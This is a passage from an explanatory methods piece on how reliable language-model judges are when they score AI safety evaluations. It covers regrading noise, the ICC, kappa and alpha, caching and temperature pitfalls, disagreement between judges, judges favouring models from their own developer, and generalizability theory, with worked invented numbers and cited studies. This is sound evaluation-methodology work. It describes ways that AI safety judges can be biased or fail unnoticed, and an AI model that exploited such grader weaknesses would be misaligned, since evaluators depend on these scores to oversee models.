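The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A second language model is the cheapest source of a second score, but also the most likely to violate this assumption, because models trained on similar text may make similar errors.

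Suppose that a judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.50, a second judge's have a reliability of 0.80, and both reflect the same harm. If their errors are unrelated, the two sets of ratings will correlate at √(0.50 × 0.80), or 0.63, and the method will correctly return 0.50. If their errors correlate at 0.4, the correlation between the ratings rises to 0.76 and the method returns 0.72, which is supposed to be a minimum but is well above the true reliability of 0.50.

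Contreras found a likely example of such a shared error. Across 25 models, verbosity ratings from a panel of three language-model judges correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The judges seem to have relied much more on length than people did. Averaging several judges' scores, or checking that they agree, can't reveal a bias they all share.

### Whether one question is enough

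Even a reliable single rating may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure. John Rossiter, a marketing researcher, has argued since 2002 that one good question is enough when all raters understand what they are rating and the attribute has one clear meaning. Intention to buy a particular product is a standard example. In such cases, extra questions tend to be near-synonyms that raise alpha but add little information or bring in other meanings.

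Ang and Eisend (2018), in *Single versus Multiple Measurement of Attitudes*, tested this on 189 advertising studies with nearly 40,000 participants. In 21 of 22 tests, the size of an advertising effect didn't depend significantly on how many questions measured people's attitudes. They take this as strong support for Rossiter, but many of their comparisons were too imprecise to show whether the number of questions matters. In one, the average effect was −0.22 with single questions and +0.20 with longer scales, yet the difference wasn't significant. They also describe a study by Diamantopoulos and colleagues in which some single questions predicted brand attitudes as well as longer scales did, but most did worse.

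The best evidence for single questions comes from Matthews, Pineault and Hong (2022), in *Normalizing the Use of Single-Item Measures*. They wrote one question for each of 91 concepts from workplace psychology, and judged the validity of 75 of them to be very good or extensive. How well a question performed was unrelated to how broad experts considered its concept, which counts against the usual advice to keep single questions for narrow concepts. Reliability varied a lot. When people answered again after a day, it was 0.73 for emotional attachment to an employer but only 0.47 for abuse by a supervisor. They also excluded concepts that the literature defined inconsistently, which would probably have ruled out harm.

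Fuchs and Diamantopoulos (2009) take a middle position in *Using single-item measures for construct measurement in management research*. They accept a single question when the concept is concrete and has one dimension, when it plays a minor part in the study, and when nobody needs fine distinctions. They advise against using one to track change over time, since a different answer might reflect a real change, noise or the circumstances in which the question was asked.

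"Harmful" fails most of these conditions. It is clear which response is being rated, but the attribute combines how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is, how much the response adds to what a search would find, and whether the model complied. In the dog example, some of these suggest a high score and others a low one. Safety is also usually the main subject of the study, and small differences between models matter. Keough found that a judge's verdict on whether a model had refused explained only 29% of the variance in the same judge's sycophancy scores, so one safety rating can be a poor substitute for another that seems related.

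"Deceptive" is even harder to judge, because it depends on what the model had reason to believe as well as on what it wrote. Single ratings work much better for narrower questions. One rating is enough for concrete questions such as whether a response names a dose or contradicts a document in the prompt.

Fuchs and Diamantopoulos allow one exception at the other extreme, where a concept has so many parts that a single overall question works best. For example, people asked about their job satisfaction can weigh up pay, colleagues and hours for themselves. But a judge doesn't have the authority on harm that people have on their own satisfaction. The main practical argument for short questionnaires, that people get bored and stop answering, doesn't apply to a language model either.

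### Trying several values

When there is no usable second measure, an evaluator can assume a value for the scores' reliability and work out what it implies. Fuchs and Diamantopoulos call this better than assuming no error at all but still unsatisfactory, because nobody can check the assumed value. Trying several values to see which conclusions change is more useful.

The table does this for the 400 ratings with an SD of 1.2. The third and fifth rows assume true scores and errors are normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation on a 1 to 5 scale. The fourth row assumes the other variable has no error.

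| Assumed reliability | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval around the mean | ±0.12 | ±0.12 | ±0.12 |
| Standard error of measurement for one rating | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Chance that a response rated 4 has a higher true score than one rated 3 | 72% | 82% | 96% |
| True correlation behind an observed correlation of 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Share of true scores above a cutoff that 2.3% of ratings exceed | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

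The mean is equally precise in every column, so a claim about the model's average rating doesn't depend on the assumed reliability. Selecting individual responses for human review does depend on it, because at a reliability of 0.5 more than a quarter of pairs rated 3 and 4 would be in the wrong order.

The last row matters most for rare, severe harm. Because ordinary responses are far more common than severe ones, noise pushes more ordinary responses over a high cutoff than it pulls severe ones below it, so the ratings overstate how many responses are severe. The claim that at least 1% of responses are truly this severe holds if reliability is 0.9 but fails if it is 0.7, and the 400 ratings cannot show which value is closer to the true reliability.

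## Grading the same response again

The easiest way to get a second measurement is to use the same judge again. The evaluator takes a random sample of the scored responses, sends each one back with the same rubric and settings, and compares the new ratings with the old ones. For 200 responses, this takes 200 more requests and no human labour.

Each regrading has to be a separate request, because a judge that has its earlier rating in context will tend to repeat it. For the same reason, ten ratings requested in a single reply aren't independent measurements.

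Regrading a response with the same judge and rubric measures only decoding noise, the variation in scores caused by chance in the judge's choice of words. Changing the judge or the rubric could move the scores further.

### The intraclass correlation

Here are six invented responses, each graded twice:

| Response | First rating | Second rating | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
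| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much ratings differ between responses with how much they differ for the same response. The one-way version suits independent regradings because it treats the first and second ratings as interchangeable. Its formula uses two quantities called mean squares.

The between-response mean square is the variance of the six means, 2.47, multiplied by the number of gradings, 2. That gives 4.93.

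The within-response mean square is the variance of each response's ratings, averaged over all the responses. With two ratings, the variance is half their squared difference, so it is 0.5 for B and D and 0 for the other four. The average over the six responses is 0.17.

With k gradings per response, the coefficient is

ICC = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within)

which here is (4.93 − 0.17) / (4.93 + 0.17), or 0.93.

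The within-response mean square estimates var(E). The between-response mean square estimates k × var(T) + var(E), because averaging does not remove all the noise. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by k gives a var(T) of 2.38, and 2.38 / (2.38 + 0.17) is again 0.93. So the ICC is the same share of true-score variance as before, but the evaluator has now estimated the error variance instead of assuming it. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is √0.17, or 0.41.

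Six responses are far too few in practice. If scores and errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval around 0.93 runs from 0.66 to 0.99. With 100 responses graded twice, an estimate of 0.70 would have an interval from about 0.58 to 0.79.

Some other versions of the ICC do not count a shift that affects a whole round of grading. If the provider updated the judge between rounds and the updated judge scored every response one point higher, the one-way ICC would fall, but those other ICCs would stay the same. The one-way ICC is safer when scores have to meet a fixed cutoff.

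### A response near the pass mark

Suppose the evaluator passes responses rated 1 or 2 and fails the rest. Three of the six responses fail in the first round of grading and four fail in the second, because B's rating rose from 2 to 3. D's rating also changed by one point, but D fails in both rounds.

An SEM of 0.41 on a scale from 1 to 5 can change a response's verdict. The judge gives only whole numbers, so when two gradings differ, they differ by at least a full point. For example, a response with this much noise might get a 2 in 79% of gradings and a 3 in the other 21%. Its true score is 2.21, which passes, yet about one grading in five fails it, and two gradings would give different verdicts about a third of the time.

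A rough 95% band extends 1.96 times the SEM of 0.41, or 0.8, either side of a rating. The line is halfway between 2 and 3, so ratings of 2 and 3 are too close to it to settle the verdict, while ratings of 1, 4 and 5 are far enough away. An evaluator short of money could therefore regrade only the 2s and 3s, which make up 50 of the 200 invented responses from the first section. Averaging five gradings of each would cut the SEM to 0.41 / √5, or 0.18.

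This assumes that all responses are equally noisy, which they rarely are. Four of the six responses in the table showed no noise. The responses whose scores changed are worth reading because they often reveal a gap in the rubric. The response about the dog and the chocolate would probably be among them.

### How much judges disagree with themselves

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models grade 58 responses 50 times each on a 10-point scale. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rating was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Ratings of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so the 95% margin of error for a single rating was about ±1.2 points.

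These coefficients are well below 0.93, but the judges weren't noisier than the invented one. Their noise of 0.60 on a 10-point scale is a smaller share of the scale than the invented judge's 0.41 on a 5-point scale. The coefficients are low mainly because Yagubyan deliberately chose good responses, which averaged 9.3 or 9.4 out of 10, and this restricted the range of scores.

A judge with no decoding noise has an ICC of 1 on any set of responses that don't all get the same score. KR-20 can be below 1 even without scoring error. Zhu gives an example of a KR-20 of 0.52 that an error-free scorer would also have produced. With a noisy judge, the ICC depends on which responses are chosen, so the SEM should always be reported with it.

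Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha (not Cronbach's), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For spotting summaries that contradicted their source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. For choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of those comparisons. Using up to ten runs did not significantly change the estimates.

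Correcting for chance is especially important in safety testing, where most responses are harmless. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that applies to 95% of cases. Two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time. A judge that agrees with itself on 91% of such responses may therefore be doing little better than guessing.

An earlier, often cited experiment gave worse results. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked three small open models to pick the best of five responses to each of 55 questions, and repeated every request 100 times. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, McDonald's omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and a lower temperature didn't always raise it.

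These omegas are hard to interpret. Omega is meant for scores, but the judges chose letters from A to E, which have no natural order. The formula also describes all 100 repeats pooled together. Taken literally, an omega of 0.70 for 100 repeats means a reliability of about 0.02 for one, which seems too low even for these models. When the same judges only had to mark answers right or wrong against a reference answer, omega was 0.99. Reliability evidently depends heavily on the task, and rating harm without a reference answer is closer to the harder task of choosing a letter.

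All of these judges are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that newer and larger models were generally more consistent, so an evaluator should regrade responses with the judge they are using instead of relying on a published reliability coefficient.

### One grading or the mean of ten

A reliability coefficient can describe a single rating or the mean of several. If the coefficient for a single rating is between 0 and 1, the coefficient for the mean is always higher. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the two separately, but many papers don't. For the six invented responses, the ICC is 0.93 for one rating and 0.97 for the mean of two. Cronbach's alpha, which also describes the two ratings combined, is 0.96 for the same table.

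*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* used GPT-4.1-mini, at a temperature of 0.1, to grade rounds of trading on a scale from 1 to 4. The judge graded a random sample of 500 of the 11,250 rounds ten times. Omega for these repeated gradings was 0.996, almost the same as alpha.

That figure describes ten gradings combined, whereas the study's main results use one grading per seller per round. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula round gives the reliability of one grading, where R is the reliability of K gradings combined:

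r = R / (K − (K − 1) × R) = 0.996 / (10 − 9 × 0.996) = 0.96

Krippendorff's alpha, which describes single ratings, was 0.948 in the same study, roughly the same as the corrected reliability of 0.96. That is still excellent. The correction matters more for lower coefficients, since a reliability of 0.90 for ten gradings would mean only 0.47 for one.

Averaging over responses can also hide noise in single ratings. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three-turn conversations about images, in which the user's harmful purpose either emerges gradually or is clear from the start. GPT-5-mini rated how safely the models behaved on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers regraded the same outputs from five models three times, and the standard deviations of the safety scores ranged from 0.004 to 0.066.

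These appear to be standard deviations of each model's mean score, not of single ratings. If a mean covered 1,600 conversations, a single-rating SEM of 0.6 would contribute only 0.6 / √1600, or 0.015, to its error. Most of the published figures are about that size. They are good evidence that the judge's noise hardly affects comparisons between models, but a reader can't use them to decide whether to trust the rating of one conversation.

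Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, report how much both mean scores and single-case scores varied when grading was repeated. GPT-4o mini graded 200 cases per task ten times each, on scales from 0 to 1 for qualities such as whether an answer was faithful to its source. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. For a single case, the standard deviation over the ten gradings averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, or about 0.2 points on a 1 to 5 scale.

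That is fairly steady for a single rating. But the intervals were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, and Dalerci and colleagues advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

### Perfect consistency from a cache

A regrading experiment is valid only if the judge processes the response again each time, which may not happen. To save money, some software stores each reply and returns the stored copy whenever it receives an identical request, and all the requests in a regrading experiment are identical.

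Anand (2026) had every response graded three times in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, but the service that passed requests to the judges returned stored replies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the estimated noise was zero. Anand noticed the problem only because the logs recorded an identifier for each reply, and the repeats had the same identifiers as the originals.

Evaluators can guard against this by switching off response caching and checking that every grading has its own identifier. They can also look at the judge's written explanations. Two identical ratings are unremarkable, but two identical paragraphs of reasoning are suspicious unless the temperature is zero. (Prompt caching, which stores the processing of the input and generates a new reply each time, doesn't cause the problem.)

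A coefficient of exactly 1 is therefore a reason to check the logs, and so are missing grades. Anand also found that some judges returned empty replies when the reply length limit was too low. If a judge tends to fail on difficult responses, excluding those responses will make it look more consistent than it is.

### Temperature zero

Many evaluators set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Suppose the judge in the dog example gives its rating without writing out any reasoning first. At ordinary settings, it gives a 3 in 60% of runs and a 2 in the rest. At temperature zero, it gives a 3 every time and the SEM falls to 0. The judge still assigns substantial probability to a 2, but the ratings no longer show it.

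Temperature zero can also change how many responses the judge flags. If the judge would call each of 100 borderline responses harmful in 30% of gradings at ordinary settings, it would flag about 30 of them in one round of grading there, but none at temperature zero. Grading them again at temperature zero would give the same result.

In Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's experiment, every omega at temperature zero was exactly 1, even for a judge and benchmark whose omega was 0.42 at temperature 0.25. They call this "fixed randomness" because the output is still only one of the replies the model could have given.

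The evidence that temperature zero makes a judge less accurate is weak. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared verdicts on summaries with human labels and found that setting the temperature to zero lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. They describe this as a loss of performance, but it is no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. Taking the majority verdict of three ordinary runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, and for two of the three judges the majority beat the best single run. This gain is a better reason to prefer several gradings at ordinary settings to one at temperature zero.

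Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove the noise either. Dalerci and colleagues did this and also fixed the random seed, but their ten gradings still varied. They point out that OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical outputs under these settings.

Yagubyan tested temperature on a different task, in which the judge chose the better of two responses. The share of verdicts that differed from the judge's majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to the provider's hardware and software. Some of it may instead come from the order of the two responses, which the main experiment shuffled between trials. If the temperature test did the same, a judge that favours whichever response comes first would change its verdict even without any randomness.

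An evaluator should regrade responses at the settings that produced the original scores, because the aim is to measure the noise in those scores. If the temperature was zero, it is worth regrading a second sample at a higher temperature to find borderline responses.

A judge that gives a response the same score every time may still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models grade 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores' correlations with the average of nine human ratings were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

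Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, since their ratings correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. LLaMA-3-8B also scored the responses 23 points too high on average, and regrading the same responses would not have revealed that.

### New responses from the target model

Regrading uses a saved response, so it doesn't measure the target model's randomness. Suppose the target refuses the dog question seven times in ten and names a poison the other three times. If the evaluator saved a refusal, the judge might give it a score of 1 in all ten gradings. The ICC and the SEM would look ideal, but the evaluator wouldn't know that the target sometimes names a poison.

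Measuring this randomness requires new responses to the same prompts. If the judge grades each new response once, the scores for one prompt vary for two reasons, and regrading makes it possible to separate them:

variance across new responses = variance from the target model + variance from the judge

If the scores of new responses to the same prompt have an average variance of 0.90, and regrading shows that the judge's error variance is 0.17, the other 0.73 comes from differences among the target model's responses. Grading each saved response more times would then help very little, and the money would be better spent on new responses.

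Anand used new responses to check how often noise alone makes two systems look different. For twelve of the tested systems, he collected two more sets of responses with the same settings and treated each set as if it came from a separate system. These copies are all the same system, so any gap between their scores must be noise.

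## Changing the judge and the wording of its instructions

Suppose one judge gives the dog response a 3 in all ten regradings and another gives it a 1 in all ten. Neither shows any decoding noise, so regrading can't help an evaluator choose between them, and the published score depends on which judge the evaluator happened to use. The choice of rubric wording is similarly arbitrary, and Zhu points out that if an evaluator uses only one phrasing, the scores include the effect of that phrasing.

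To measure both effects, the evaluator keeps the saved responses fixed, sends them to judges from several developers, and gives every judge several paraphrases of the rubric. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) paired 37 language models with five styles of judge prompt on eight sets of test cases, six of them about harmful or otherwise unwanted output. The style that best matched one person's labels depended heavily on the model, so trying the paraphrases on one judge isn't enough. The study also had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked the material they were meant to grade. A comparison of judges should count such missing grades, since they probably fall on the worst responses.

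The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade their own and each other's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversation questions scored from 1 to 10. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02, which tied for the top, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 5.99, the lowest mean in the comparison. On MindEval, a set of simulated therapy sessions scored partly for safety, four of the five judges ranked the models identically. The scores still differed. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.04 out of 5 from one judge and 3.39 from another, so whether a model meets a fixed pass mark could depend on the judge.

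### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which two judges give the same score. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what the judges would reach if each kept its own mix of labels but handed them out at random. Here two judges label three invented batches of 200 responses:

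| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both label it safe | 190 | 185 | 95 |
| Only the first labels it harmful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second labels it harmful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both label it harmful | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

In batch 1, each judge labels 97.5% of the responses safe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%. The judges' actual agreement, 95%, is no better than chance. They flag ten responses in total, with no overlap, so a kappa near zero fairly describes how well they agree about harm.

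But kappa is unstable with so few flags. If both judges had also flagged one of the 190 responses that neither flagged, kappa would have risen from −0.03 to 0.14. Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts as well as the coefficient. Readers can also use the counts to see how many of the responses flagged by at least one judge were flagged by both, which was 0 of 10, 5 of 15 and 95 of 105 in the three batches.

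*Autorubric* (2026) gives a real example of this prevalence problem. A language model checked answers to chemistry questions against a list of criteria, and its kappa with the human grader was about 0 for criteria that more than 89% of answers met. On a criterion that 93% of answers met, a judge could be right 93% of the time by marking every answer as meeting it.

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, usually by squaring them:

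weighted κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)

If the two columns of ratings for responses A to F in the previous section had come from two judges, ordinary kappa would be 0.59. Weighted kappa would be 0.92, because both disagreements were of a single point. Weighting is essential on long scales, where exact matches are rare. *iRULER* (2026) compares experts' essay marks out of 100 with a language model's and reports a weighted kappa of 0.68.

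Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges and tolerates missing grades:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha estimates the disagreement expected by chance from all the judges' ratings pooled together, so it is lower when one judge is harsher than the others. Suppose half of the first judge's ratings are 2s and half are 3s, and the second judge always gives exactly one point more. The two judges' ratings correlate perfectly, but alpha is 0 because the mean squared difference between their ratings of the same response is 1, the same as between two ratings drawn at random from the pool.

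### Six judges and six safety criteria

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to safety ratings in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They used 300 prompts asking for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether someone should get a credit card, and 56 prompts about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. They generated responses to all of them with GPT-4o-mini, then used Google Translate to translate the prompts and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

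Two of the six judges were Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered six yes/no questions about every response: whether it was safe, was helpful, refused, gave enough warnings, explained itself, and handled cultural details well. For the English versions, the six judges agreed with one another as follows:

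| Criterion | Regulated fields: agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Violence and crime: agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

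Percentage agreement alone is misleading. In the helpfulness row, it is 90% in both groups, but alpha is 0.19 in one and 0.78 in the other. The judges agreed no more than expected by chance on whether regulated advice was safe, and this was also true in Arabic, Hindi and Telugu. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed most from the other judges. It marked most of this advice unsafe and matched them on only 45% of safety verdicts.

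The judges did much better on violence and crime, although alpha for safety fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu. This was probably an easy test because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused these requests or gave standard disclaimers. Judges that agree a refusal is safe may still disagree about a response that gives partial help.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge agreed with itself when the same response appeared in different languages. On the safety of regulated advice, Command A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09, while Claude Haiku 4.5's matched 80.0% of the time with an alpha of 0.58. GPT-4o-mini, which was grading its own responses, gave every response the same label, so its verdicts matched 100% of the time and its alpha was undefined. Ranking the judges by raw agreement would therefore be misleading, because it would put GPT-4o-mini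 first.

GPT-4o-mini rewrote each piece of regulated advice in ten ways, for example more formally or with the conclusion first. The consistency of each judge's safety verdicts across the rewrites, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Verdicts on refusal were more consistent, with alphas from 0.63 to 0.82. Some of the inconsistency may be legitimate, because one rewrite hedged the advice and another cut it to a sentence or two, which could affect whether a response contains enough warnings or explanation.

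### Rewording the rubric

That study reworded the responses and kept one rubric. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi and colleagues kept the responses the same and varied the scoring prompts. They gave seven judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos in five words, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five words. The judges scored summaries, dialogue, helpfulness and generated images, so the results may not carry over to safety.

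They analysed the scores with a graded response model, which psychometricians use for exam questions with several possible marks. The scored sample takes the place of the student, and each wording of the prompt takes the place of a question. The chance that a sample gets a rating of at least k is

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b_k)))

where θ is the sample's underlying quality, a is how sharply the wording separates good samples from bad ones, and b_k is the threshold for a rating of k. Every wording has its own a and b_k, but θ stays the same because the sample hasn't changed.

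In a safety evaluation, θ could stand for harmfulness. Suppose the dog response has a θ of 0.2, a is 2, and the original rubric has a threshold of 0 for a rating of 3. The chance of a rating of 3 or more is then 60%. If a paraphrase moves the threshold to 0.5, the chance falls to 35%, although the response is as harmful as before.

The analysis has two phases. The first checks whether each judge is consistent across wordings, and the second compares the scores of the judges that pass with human ratings. To pass, a judge has to meet two conditions.

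The first condition is that C_V, a measure of sensitivity to wording, is at most 0.10. To calculate it, the researchers grouped the samples by rating for each wording and measured how much θ varied within each group. They then divided the standard deviation of this figure across the four wordings by its mean. The second condition is a reliability of at least 0.7, calculated as the variance of the estimated θs divided by the sum of that variance and the average estimation error. No judge met both conditions on every criterion.

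Much of this would not have shown up in McDonald's omega. When GPT-4o-mini rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, omega across the four wordings was 0.96, but C_V was 0.92. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the six image scores, omega was between 0.91 and 0.97, while C_V was at least 1.00.

Omega can stay high even when a paraphrase changes the ratings, because it depends on how similarly the wordings rank the samples. If a paraphrase raised each of the 200 invented ratings from the first section by a point, the ranking would stay the same. But the share of ratings at or above a cutoff of 3 would rise from 25% to 40%.

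C_V doesn't show how many points the scores moved, and because it is a ratio, it can be large even when the variation within each rating is tiny. This may partly explain why the image scores, which used an 11-point scale, had some of the highest C_V values. An evaluator can learn more from the mean score and the share of flagged responses under each wording.

The test was also mild in one respect, since another author would change far more than five words. Choi and colleagues treat a full rewrite as a new instrument that needs its own check. On the other hand, their published prompt for summaries gives the scale as 1 to 3 in one line and 1 to 5 in another. If the judges received it in that form, the contradiction may have caused some of the instability.

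More detailed definitions of the criteria generally made scores on the dialogue task less sensitive to wording. Asking the judge to reason before scoring reduced this sensitivity further for some judges but roughly doubled C_V for GPT-4o-mini.

The reliability condition is harder to defend. Zhu objects that the reliability figure also depends on how much the samples differ, and varying the prompt doesn't remove that dependence.

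The results from Choi and colleagues support this objection. When the seven judges marked whether dialogue replies were understandable, their reliabilities were between 0.34 and 0.53. When they marked whether the same replies used a given fact, also a yes/no question, their reliabilities were between 0.70 and 0.73. Nearly all the replies were probably understandable, which left little variation to detect. This is more likely than all seven models being able to recognise the use of a fact but not an understandable sentence.

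### Estimating judge effects and results together

An evaluator who has scores from several judges can estimate the judges' biases and the difference between target models in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a regression for this at the UK AI Security Institute:

underlying score = baseline + judge effect + target-model effect

Estimated thresholds turn the underlying score into a rating, as in the graded response model. The regression can include human graders and gives an interval for each effect. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a difference between graders as too small to matter if its whole interval lies within about 0.18 of zero in log-odds. A shift of 0.18 would raise a 50% chance of reaching a cutoff to about 54.5%.

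A further term for each pair of judge and target model can detect favouritism. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short guide to the method, lists a tendency to favour models of the judge's own family among the known biases. Here are invented mean harm ratings in which judge A and target A come from one developer, and judge B and target B from another:

| | Target A | Target B |
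|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Judge B | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Judge B is half a point harsher than judge A on average across the targets, and target A looks half a point safer than the other target on average across the judges. But the gap between the targets is 0.8 points with judge A and 0.2 with judge B, so an evaluator who used only judge A would report a gap four times as large as one who used only judge B.

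We can't tell from these four numbers which judge is biased. Judge A might favour its relative by 0.6, judge B might favour its own relative by 0.6, or each might do so by 0.3. Scores from an unbiased human grader would help to distinguish these cases.

The regression can also explain low agreement. In one example by Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero because the human graders consistently gave higher scores than the language models. Subtracting each grader's average effect raised alpha substantially, which showed that most of the disagreement was a steady offset and not noise. An offset is easier to correct than noise, for example by moving the cutoff, but it is still present if the evaluator publishes one judge's raw scores. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large these biases are in real judges.

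### Errors that judges share

High agreement can make a panel of judges look more accurate than it is. Suppose three judges each miss 20 of 100 harmful responses. If their errors are independent, any two judges agree on about 68 responses, and a majority vote misses only about 10. If they all miss the same 20, they agree on all 100, but the majority vote misses 20, about twice as many.

A regression on judges' scores also can't detect an error that every judge shares. Zhu and colleagues define each judge's bias relative to the panel's average, so a shared bias becomes part of that average.

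The disagreement about regulated advice may be a real case in which a majority vote would have overruled the only judge that applied the rubric as written. The rubric that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used lists advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance could have negative consequences, as an example of unsafe content. On a literal reading, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right to mark most of these responses unsafe, and the other five judges were mostly wrong.

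One response, for example, predicted a credit score of 700 to 750 for a woman in Nairobi, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the English version safe and the Hindi translation unsafe, and a human annotator agreed with the unsafe label.

Models from one developer may share more errors than models from different ones, since they often share training data and methods. In a separate task from the same study, the judges rated the requests instead of the responses, and the two Google models were the least likely to call requests in regulated fields harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 45% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 13%, compared with 68% to 81% for the other four judges. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two models, which also differed a lot from each other.

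Judges from different developers can make the same error. The five judges that mostly accepted the regulated advice came from four companies. Choosing judges from different developers is still a sensible precaution, but detecting an error that the whole panel makes requires an outside reference, such as labels from human experts.

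## Working out how many prompts, judges and repeats are needed

Regrading the same responses measures a judge's noise, and using several judges shows how much the choice of judge matters. An evaluator with a limited budget still has to decide how to divide it among prompts, judges and repeated gradings of each response. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides a way to calculate this.

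Generalizability theory has two steps. A pilot, called a generalizability study, varies several facets at once, such as prompts, judges and repeats, and estimates how much variance each one adds to the scores. A decision study then puts those variances into a formula that predicts how reliable a larger evaluation would be, before anyone runs it.

### The error formula

Suppose ten target models answer the same 30 prompts in the pilot, and three judges grade every response twice, which takes 1,800 gradings. The evaluator wants to compare the models' mean scores. The error variance of one model's mean is

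error variance = V(model × prompt) / P + V(model × judge) / J + V(model × prompt × judge) / (P × J) + V(noise) / (P × J × R)

where P is the number of prompts, J is the number of judges and R is the number of times each judge grades each response. The pilot estimates each V:

- V(model × prompt) is large if models have different weak spots, so that another set of prompts would favour other models. If the pilot saves one response per prompt, this variance also includes the target model's luck with that response.
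- V(model × judge) is large if judges are harsher on some models than on others, for example because of writing style. This happens on every prompt, so adding prompts doesn't reduce it.
- V(model × prompt × judge) covers a judge's peculiar reaction to one response, such as a judge that always objects to the chocolate in the dog example.
- V(noise) is decoding noise.

The reliability of the models' mean scores, which this theory calls the generalizability coefficient, is then

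reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + error variance)

The formula leaves out a judge's overall harshness and a prompt's overall difficulty, because they cancel out in a comparison between models. If the evaluator instead compares one model's score with a fixed pass mark, harshness and difficulty count as error too.

### What a single grading can't separate

Suppose a judge gives one response a 4, although the averages for that model, prompt and judge predict a 3. If the judge grades each response only once, the pilot data can't show whether the judge would give this one a 4 every time, so only the sum of V(model × prompt × judge) and V(noise) can be estimated. As Anand points out, the noise floor can't be computed from a single run.

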